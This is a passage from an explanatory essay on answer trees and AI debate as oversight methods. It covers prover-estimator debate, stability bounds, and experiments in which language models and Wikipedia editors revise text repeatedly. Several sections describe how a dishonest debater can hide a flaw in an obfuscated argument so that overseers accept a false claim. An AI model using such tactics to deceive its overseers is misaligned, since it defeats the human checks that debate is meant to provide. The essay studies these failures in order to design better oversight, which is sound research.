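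Other commenters doubted that the predictions would settle. Suppose a person estimates how many of 100 coins landed heads, can look at one coin at a time, and counts each hidden coin as half a head. If the adversary always reveals every coin, the model learns to predict the true total immediately and the adversary earns nothing. The adversary earns more by revealing one coin at random, which moves the person's estimate up or down by half a head. The model knows how every coin landed but can't predict which one the adversary will show. Hubinger replied that the adversary should consider only the effect of its next argument, not how its habits shape the model's predictions. It is uncertain whether training would produce such an adversary.

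If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the model may also report a belief that further arguments would have changed. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that question for centuries since and are still learning.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A single error at a leaf can also make a tree wrong. Researchers have studied this in AI debate, where two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims, and the opponent challenges one of them. They repeat this on the challenged sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for the human to check.

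*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) discusses how debate can fail through obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The opponent has to say which claim is false, which would mean factoring the number.

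An answer tree could reach the same result without any dishonesty. Suppose there are a million intervals, and one of them contains the smallest factor, which is enough to refute the claim. Each overseer at a leaf tries some numbers, finds no factor and writes "none here". All but one of these answers are right. Every overseer above combines them correctly, and the root answer is that the number is prime. The tree has no loops, so it settles, and everybody passes. Somebody who rechecks a thousand random leaves has a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

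Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, and suggest that debates may tend towards them in some settings. In those experiments, people debated physics questions, and judges found it hard to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one because both could be long and nearly every step that anyone checked was correct.

### Prover-estimator debate

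As a remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose letting the opponent be uncertain. They call the two debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

- Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
- Bob gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
- Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
- They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim, and the human judges the last one.

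Alice earns points when the human's judgement or Bob's new estimates differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If each claim rests on ten more and the flaw is in one of those, he is off by about one point. Alice can't earn much, because she doesn't know where he is wrong either.

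Bob could abuse this freedom by doubting sound arguments. If Alice's claim is true only when all 100 of its sub-claims are true, 1% doubt about each can be enough for Bob to reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the correct answer, the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρε.

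Suppose the council asks whether most of 99 similar toll bridges covered their costs, and Alice correctly reports that 66 did. Bob can reverse the result only if he gets at least 17 of these 66 wrong at the same time. If he is wrong about each bridge at most 5% of the time, he can reverse the result at most about 19% of the time, by getting a random 17 wrong each time he errs. This maximum is 66/17, or about 3.9, times the 5% limit. With a two-thirds majority, this factor approaches 4 as the number of claims grows, so ρ = 4. If the council instead asked whether all 99 bridges covered their costs, ρ would be 99.

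A July 2026 version of the paper corrects how this ratio treats errors that occur together. The earlier definition limited Bob's chance of error on each sub-claim, whatever the answers to the earlier ones, so being wrong about the first few bridges couldn't make him likely to be wrong about many more. With a limit of 5%, he would get 17 or more wrong only about once in 55 million attempts, so a majority of this kind passed the old test, which required ρ to be below 1. But Bob chooses his own estimates and can make his errors coincide. The corrected definition limits only how often he is wrong about each sub-claim overall, which gives ρ = 4.

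With the corrected definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d levels:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her arguments are ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η points, where p is how often her main answers are right.

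Bob can make the margin η as small as he likes by computing more. Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't gain by making her arguments fragile. But an honest Alice may lose if she knows only a fragile argument for a true claim.

These incentives weaken quickly with depth. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice can expect 1/4,096 of a point. If she gives wrong answers 10% of the time, she loses only a tenth of that, and Bob must make η even smaller to reveal the difference. The size of his strategy in the proof grows with 1/η², so each further level multiplies it by at least 16. It also grows with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so a vote over 99 bridges is far from feasible. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular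 one.

### Checking one path through the tree

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice now answers every sub-claim. Bob either shows that her argument isn't stable enough, in which case she loses, or picks one sub-claim to continue with. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because he picks at random with suitable probabilities.

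To find them, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would reverse the main answer weighs at least 1 in total. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum sum, ρ, is called fractional block sensitivity in computer science. If the main answer is wrong and he picks each sub-claim in proportion to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong one. For the 99 bridges, each of the 66 that Alice counts gets a weight of 1/17. If she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of those are wrong, so Bob's chance of finding one is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

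If the answer at the root is false, Bob reaches a wrong leaf d levels down with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Unlike the earlier result, this bound holds for each individual question. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of catching the false answer. A full tree with 99 sub-claims at every node would have 9.5 billion leaves.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. When every node has a sensitivity of at least 4 and all the leaf questions are different, a checker that must be right 95% of the time needs at least 922 human answers. This method doesn't help with obfuscated arguments about factors, because they fail if a single interval is wrong. With ten intervals at each step, ρ is therefore 10, and finding the flaw can take about as many checks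 as there are leaves.

The same method could audit a settled answer tree. A program would start at the root, choose one sub-question at each node by Bob's probabilities, and give the leaf it reached to a careful human. The proof assumes that every node combines its sub-answers by a known rule that gives the right answer whenever those sub-answers are right, but an overseer who reads ten paragraphs and forms a judgement follows no such rule. The auditor would therefore also have to check the reasoning at each node on the path. If the tree has a loop, the path may never reach a leaf.

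The audit also treats the careful human's judgement as the truth. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of leaf question, an honest Alice repeats their mistake, and the mistake passes every check.

### Stability and contraction

Contraction and ρ-stability both compare the largest error in what an overseer reads with the resulting error in what the overseer writes. Contraction requires this ratio to be below 1. For yes-or-no answers, ρ is at least 1 if some change to the sub-answers could change the result, because all the errors needed to change it might happen at once. Errors can therefore grow by a factor of ρ at every level. This is tolerable in a shallow tree, where an error passes through each level only once on its way to the root, but in a loop it can pass through the same levels any number of times.

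A tree can do well on one test and badly on the other.

| Rule | Does revision settle? | ρ | What it takes to make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every overseer always writes "build" | yes | 0 | nothing, since the answer ignores the evidence |
| Heavy traffic means a long delay, and a long delay means light traffic | no | 1 | there is no final answer |
| Build if 20 sub-answers are all yes, and they are | yes, without loops | 20 | one wrong sub-answer |
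| Build if most of 99 sub-answers are yes, and 66 are | yes, without loops | 3.9 | 17 wrong sub-answers |

The overseers in the first row pass both tests, because neither ρ nor c measures whether a rule is right. Li and colleagues exclude them by also requiring that correct sub-answers lead to the correct answer.

Stability can also conflict with evidence. If a survey finds that the riverbed can't support a bridge, a council shouldn't build one just because 66 other bridges paid for themselves. One sub-answer must be able to overrule all the rest. By Li and colleagues' definition, adding such a veto to the majority rule raises ρ by only 1, from about 4 to about 5. If every node on five levels has one veto, the chance of catching a false answer in a single attempt falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 3,125. With 20 vetoes at every node, it falls to about 1 in 8 million. A tree can therefore work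 with a few decisive facts at each node, but not with a long list of conditions that must all hold.

Designers can make a fragile argument more stable by replacing each claim with a vote over many pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this works if the pieces are independent, but their protocol doesn't check whether they are. Suppose 66 of 99 reports say that the riverbed is sound, and all 66 copied this from the same faulty survey. Bob can check any report and find that Alice has described it correctly. The vote is stable and the tree is consistent, even though the riverbed is too soft to support the bridge.

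## What happens when language models and people revise repeatedly?

Researchers have had language models revise the same text up to 300 times in a row, and Wikipedia's editors have been revising one another's work for more than two decades. Nearly all the experiments with models revise a single text rather than a tree. Each is equivalent to a single node whose overseer reads only the last draft, which is a loop of length one. These experiments are useful because they measure how real overseers behave, which the theorems have to assume. Exceptions include a study in which fifty agents edited linked answers, and others in which several models exchanged answers to the same question.

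### Improving a text until nothing changes

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. In every round, they gave the model the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, and asked it to make the abstract clearer and more concise without changing its content. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely word.

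| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came through some round unchanged | 50 | 47 |
| Average number of rounds before this happened | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 46 | 28 |

At temperature 0, four abstracts changed in the tenth round after an earlier round had left them unchanged, and at the default temperature at least 19 did. The model is therefore not a fixed function, since a fixed function that left an abstract unchanged once would do so in every later round. Its revisions settle only in the sense that little changes any more. The remaining edits resemble the small errors whose effect is bounded when the rules contract.

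At the default temperature, the first round changed about 6.5% of the text. In the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted, each round's change is a constant 0.7% plus a part that shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, so the second round changes 3.0% of the text and the third 1.6%. These shrinking changes are consistent with a contraction, but the experiment can't establish one, because a contraction brings different starting texts closer together and each abstract had only one starting text.

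*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) tested repeated revision from different starting texts. GPT-5.1 rewrote 230 Java snippets five times to make them more readable, and the share of lines it left unchanged rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. It also rewrote a copy of each snippet without comments and another with meaningless names. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the originals and the copies without comments went from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the originals and the copies with meaningless names went from 0.85 to about 0.87. Peitek and colleagues see this as convergence towards a common style. That may be right, but the originals and the copies without comments moved apart, which a contraction would not allow, so two nearly identical drafts could settle on noticeably different texts.

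A text that has settled has not necessarily improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts from Wu and colleagues' experiment and ranked the last version highest every time. This is one language model's rating of another's style, and abstracts are an easy case because the facts are already on the page. Rewriting a program can stop it from working, and in Peitek and colleagues' experiment every round of rewriting broke a few programs.

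### Tasks that don't allow a pass

Paraphrasing gives a different result. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 paraphrase texts repeatedly for 15 rounds. The texts mostly alternated between two forms. With GPT-4o-mini, a sentence differed from its version two rounds earlier by only 17% on average.

Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, rotated among four models, and raised the temperature until the output became nonsense, but the alternating cycle remained. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round barely weakened it. Swapping words around weakened it more, as did continuing from a randomly chosen candidate paraphrase instead of the most likely one.

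The instruction probably explains much of this. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so a fixed point would violate the task. But the version from the round before is always an acceptable answer. An overseer who must write something different forms a negative loop with one node. Wang and colleagues report similar cycles for other tasks that a model can undo, including polishing, which is close to what GPT-5.5 did with the abstracts. Their score for polishing measures only how much a text resembles the version two rounds earlier, though, so a text that had stopped changing would score even higher.

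In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite text for 50 rounds. When models always chose the likeliest word, most sentences soon stopped changing or entered a short cycle. One model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling delayed the repetition, and longer sentences usually went through more versions before repeating. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 rounds, although individual sentences in them often did. A program that checks an answer tree only for repeated pages could therefore miss cycles in individual sentences.

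Geng and colleagues also point out that if the same random revision is applied repeatedly to two different starting texts, probability theory guarantees a limit on how far the results diverge. The relative entropy between the probabilities of the sentences each text could become never increases. This is weaker than a contraction, because the relative entropy may also never decrease. The two runs could remain in separate groups of sentences or alternate between them forever.

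In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate short programs that steer an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row. Of 150 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 71% produced fewer than 100 different programs. 87% of the runs used fewer than 20 program structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turns left or right. A conventional algorithm that made random changes produced about 270 different programs with 143 structures.

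The wording of the instruction made a large and unpredictable difference. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures per run, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. The model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning never repeated a program in one of its runs.

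A revision task can also keep a text changing without making it cycle. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave a small model one sentence about the power of music and ran two loops of 50 rounds each. In the first, the model made the sentence more fluent, and after about 20 rounds its meaning stayed within a narrow range. In the second, the model summarised the sentence and then negated its main idea abstractly. Two strict negations would restore the original, as in a yes-or-no loop, but an abstract negation can go in many directions, and the text wandered without settling or returning. The experiment used only one model and one sentence, so it shows only that such wandering can happen.

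Revision can settle only if overseers are allowed to leave an answer unchanged. Ought's rule allows this, since an overseer can either make a small improvement or pass. A system that rewards overseers for each edit would push them to keep making changes.

### Repairing and damaging programs

Allowing overseers to pass helps only if they can tell when nothing is wrong. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly search the same programs for bugs. The programs were 800 programming contest entries, some correct and some faulty, and hidden tests checked whether each program worked after every round. The models saw only the current code, with no record of earlier edits. In one version of the experiment they wrote out the whole file each round, and in the other they wrote one patch that replaced a few lines to fix the most important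 bug.

Let a be the repair rate, the chance that a round makes a faulty program correct, and b the damage rate, the chance that it makes a correct program faulty. Suppose that nothing else about a program matters. If a share p of the programs is correct now, the share after another round is:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The share stays the same when as many programs break as recover, which means pb = (1 − p)a, or p = a/(a + b). If the current share is higher than that, another round breaks more programs than it fixes.

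With patches, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a = 0.062 and b = 0.293 in runs that began with correct programs, so the long-run share of correct programs is 0.062/0.355, or 17%. Each round multiplies the difference between the current share and this long-run share by 1 − a − b = 0.645. A collection that starts entirely correct would therefore be about 27% correct after five rounds. The table applies the same formula to the model's other rates at temperature 0.

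| Type of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Patch | faulty | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Whole file | correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Whole file | faulty | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

These shares are only rough estimates. If the rates depended only on whether a program was correct, they would be the same from either start, but the share for whole-file edits is 20% from one start and 58% from the other. Some programs are also easier to break than others. Suppose a model never touches half of the correct programs and breaks 58.6% of the rest in each round. The average damage rate in the first round is again 0.293, yet at least half of them stay correct forever. At temperature 0, a run also ends in a fixed point or a cycle, and a program that reaches a correct fixed point stays correct,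 whereas in the two-state model every program keeps switching between correct and incorrect.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact shares. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a higher damage rate than repair rate in every setting, and the gap was large for both models with patches. But both models are small, and they had no tests to run and no description of what the program should do, so stronger models with more information may do much better.

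Patches also led to more and longer cycles. In one run, Gemini wrote that a length should be l − k + 1, but its patch replaced that expression with l − k. In the next round it criticised l − k + 1 but put it back. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that rewrites the whole file can keep the program's logic consistent, while a patch in one place may require another elsewhere. Every local edit in an answer tree is a patch, because the overseer can't change the other nodes that depend on the edited one.

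Rewriting everything is also risky when the text is long. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They paired each task with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files. A model that made no errors would reproduce the original document after ten such pairs.

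Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, among the strongest models at the time, had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models kept intact. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models did about six percentage points worse than without them.

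A model that sees only the latest version can't restore what an earlier round deleted, so repair is close to impossible in this setup. The losses slowed, though. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first pair of edits. At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten pairs, but it kept 71.5%. Still, no model's average score rose from one pair to the next.

### Fifty linked clocks

The experiment closest to an answer tree is in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026). Fifty agents arranged in a ring, each a separate call to a language model, estimated the time of day at which an event peaked. In the main comparison, each agent saw the latest estimates of its five or seven nearest neighbours on either side and was told to give equal weight to its own last estimate and to theirs. All the agents updated at once, usually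 for 30 rounds. Their starting estimates covered the 24 hours once, in order around the ring, so neighbours began about half an hour apart.

When GPT-5 mini used more than minimal reasoning, this pattern survived in all 20 trials. Neighbours nearly agreed, but together the fifty answers covered the whole day. An agent at 3 p.m. had as many neighbours just before 3 as just after, so their average was also 3 p.m. and the agent kept its answer. The group therefore had no common answer even though every agent followed its instructions.

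In this ring, overseers that reasoned more carefully kept the pattern of disagreement more stable. Their instruction amounts to moving halfway towards the neighbours' average. They moved 47% to 49% of the way with more reasoning, but only 22% with minimal reasoning, where their random deviations were also much larger.

Hirota and colleagues solved the problem by rewiring the ring at random, so that each agent kept the same number of neighbours but had different ones. All 25 of these trials ended with a common time. A pure tree should also reach a common time under exact averaging. A leaf that averages with its only neighbour stops changing once the two agree, and the same argument then applies at each higher level. This leaves aside times exactly opposite on the clock. Links between branches could bring the problem back.

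The agents began very close to the pattern they ended in, so the main trials show that the pattern can persist, but not that it tends to form. The pattern did form in two further trials in which Hirota and colleagues shuffled the starting estimates, but two trials are limited evidence. All fifty agents also had the same question, whereas the nodes of an answer tree have different ones.

A designer who checked only how well neighbours agree could easily miss the failure. Of the 90 trials in which local agreement was almost equally strong all around the group, 36 had no common answer. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of language models that form conventions through repeated local interaction, also found that local coordination and global agreement can diverge. In that study, the length of the agents' memory affected a trade-off between settling quickly and settling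 on a single convention.

Language models may fail to agree even when they can all see one another's answers. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent had a stake in which one. The groups often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more often. Most failures were stalled discussions and timeouts, not agreement on a bad value. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that wrapping the models in simple filters from classical consensus algorithms restored agreement in networks where every agent receives messages from every other.

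### Do models that exchange answers get better ones?

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares this with a majority vote among the first answers, using five copies of one model and seven tests on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows average accuracy when each copy reads all the others' answers.

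| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from the arithmetic test, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods scored about 73%. But for both models, average accuracy fell as the debate went on.

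Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever a neighbour gives an answer, the agent adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. If its five neighbours are also right 60% of the time, their answers will on average add 3 to the correct answer's weight and 2 to the wrong one's. The average weights are then 9 and 6, so the agent is still expected to be right 60% of the time.

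A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges, so each debate in this model settles on some belief. But averaged over many debates, the belief in the correct answer is no higher than at the start. Voting can do better because it combines independent answers. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time.

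The result depends on a correct answer attracting no more support than its current popularity would predict. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the vote if some agent gives a response that fits the truth closely. The theories differ on whether agents can recognise a good answer when they read one.

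Debate between models can be designed to favour the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by the agents' confidence scores raises the expected belief in the correct answer, if correct answers tend to have higher scores. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to debate and proves that their beliefs drift towards the correct answer if the training makes their private criticism of what they read favour it.

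Some models already seem to do more than average one another's beliefs. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), three agents discussed a medical case, and the probability they gave the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose above the highest value any of them had started with. If they had only averaged their beliefs, it would have stayed within the range of their starting values. In Choi and colleagues' model, though, a single rise like this could happen by chance.

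*Physics of Agents* (2026) found that, for every model tested, group majorities switched from a wrong answer to a correct one (repair) more often than from a correct answer to a wrong one (damage). These counts also depend on how many groups started out wrong, so they don't necessarily show that a wrong majority was more likely to switch than a correct one.

Agreement can also increase while accuracy falls. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates in which the prompts assigned the agents relationships with one another. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the final majority was less accurate when all the relationships were positive than when the prompts mentioned no relationships. Telling overseers that they are a friendly team could therefore make a tree look more settled than the accuracy of its answers justifies.

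Neighbouring nodes in an answer tree usually hold answers to different questions, so a majority vote among them isn't possible. But several overseers could answer the same page without seeing one another's work, and the system could keep the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, this would lower the damage rate before any exchange between nodes.

### People with one step, and people with the whole article

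*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested how well people judge single steps of short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The participants' disagreement suggests that a node's update rule could vary a good deal depending on who edits the node next. The experiment doesn't test convergence, because participants did not keep revising a shared tree.

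Wikipedia has the repeated revision that this experiment lacked, though its editors can see the whole article. They can also see every earlier version and restore one in seconds, which they call a revert. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues measured conflict by counting pairs of editors who had reverted each other. They gave more weight to pairs in which both editors had made many edits, so that the routine removal of vandalism had little effect. A few editors accounted for most of the conflict. Contested articles either reached consensus, alternated between edit wars and quiet periods, or had an edit war that never ended.

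*Opinions, Conflicts, and Consensus* (Török, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2013) models edit wars by representing the article and each editor's opinion as numbers between 0 and 1. If the article differs from an editor's opinion by more than the editor tolerates, the editor moves the article closer to that opinion. Otherwise, the editor leaves the article alone and their opinion shifts slightly towards it. Editors whose opinions are close enough also influence one another directly.

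Suppose two editors, with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, take turns revising an article, and each moves it halfway to their own opinion whenever they find it unacceptable. The article ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6. On each turn, it is 0.4 away from the editor's opinion, so the cycle continues forever if both have a tolerance below 0.4. If both tolerate a larger difference, they accept the article and their opinions move towards it. Halfway moves are damped edits, but damping can't produce an article that both editors would accept if no such article exists.

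In the full model, a fixed group of editors tends to reach consensus. If new editors replace old ones often enough, the conflict becomes permanent, because the newcomers haven't been through the process that led the others to agree. An answer tree that uses a new overseer for each edit has this problem in an extreme form, unless all the overseers share the same standards or the notes at each node explain why earlier overseers chose the answers they did.

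Programs can also repeatedly undo each other's changes. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covers Wikipedia's bots, which do routine jobs such as correcting spelling and maintaining links, from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over that period, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. Each bot followed its own rules correctly, but nobody had checked whether the rules were compatible.

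The count exaggerates the real conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) reexamined the bots' reverts and concluded that the great majority were productive routine work. For example, when a page moves, one bot may have to change a link to it that another bot created. The same distinction applies to an answer tree, where a node that returns to an old answer may be in a cycle or may be responding to new evidence.

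### Memory, revert limits and stopping rules

The model that kept changing l − k to l − k + 1 and back could see only the current code. Access to earlier versions can help, depending on how the overseer uses them. Wang and colleagues showed the paraphrasing model the previous version as well as the current one and required the new version to differ from both. The texts then repeated every three steps instead of every two. In general, forbidding an overseer to repeat any of the last n versions, including the current one, still allows a cycle of n + 1 steps.

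It would be more useful to keep a fingerprint of every version and alert an overseer when a node returns to an earlier version although the answers it depends on have not changed. Researchers detect reverts on Wikipedia similarly. The overseer could then read both versions with the reasons for each change and look for a test that decides between them. For l − k, counting the letters in one short example would be enough. Because longer texts seldom repeat word for word, the system should compare figures and conclusions as well as exact wording.

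Wikipedia also limits reverts through its three-revert rule, which lets administrators block an editor who reverts more than three times on one page within 24 hours. The rule interrupts a heated exchange and gives the editors a reason to discuss the dispute or ask others for help. But a daily limit doesn't end a cycle, because it still allows over a thousand reverts a year, and bots that revert each other slowly would never reach it. For an answer tree, a better limit would count how often a node returns to the same answer on the same evidence, however long that takes. At the limit, the system could pass the question to an overseer who sees more of the tree. If the system just kept the latest version, it might keep the wrong one, since Wang-Lin and colleagues found cycles in which one version worked and the other didn't.

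The best size for an edit depends on the length of the text. Rewriting a whole program of about 40 lines caused less damage than patching it, but rewriting documents of a few thousand words lost much of their content. A page in an answer tree should probably be short enough for an overseer to rewrite without losing anything, and should include everything that has to change together. If a page has to be long, the system could keep the original figures and quotations in a separate record that overseers can't overwrite.

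Wu and colleagues suggest stopping after two consecutive rounds that each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. This can save a lot of work on style, but it is risky for answers that matter. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams in a recipe alters a single character, an example Laban and colleagues use to explain why they didn't measure damage by counting changed letters. Majority agreement isn't a safe signal to stop either. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents who answer 17, 17 and 13, where any of the three may still change its answer after reading the others' reasoning.

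A designer could also include some questions with known answers in the tree and count how many of these answers each round repairs and how many it damages. Once damage exceeds repair, further rounds of the same kind are likely to make the tree worse, so the designer could stop or check each edit before accepting it. If a check lowered the damage rate from 0.293 to 0.01 and left the repair rate at 0.062, the long-run share of correct answers in the two-state model would rise from 17% to 86%.
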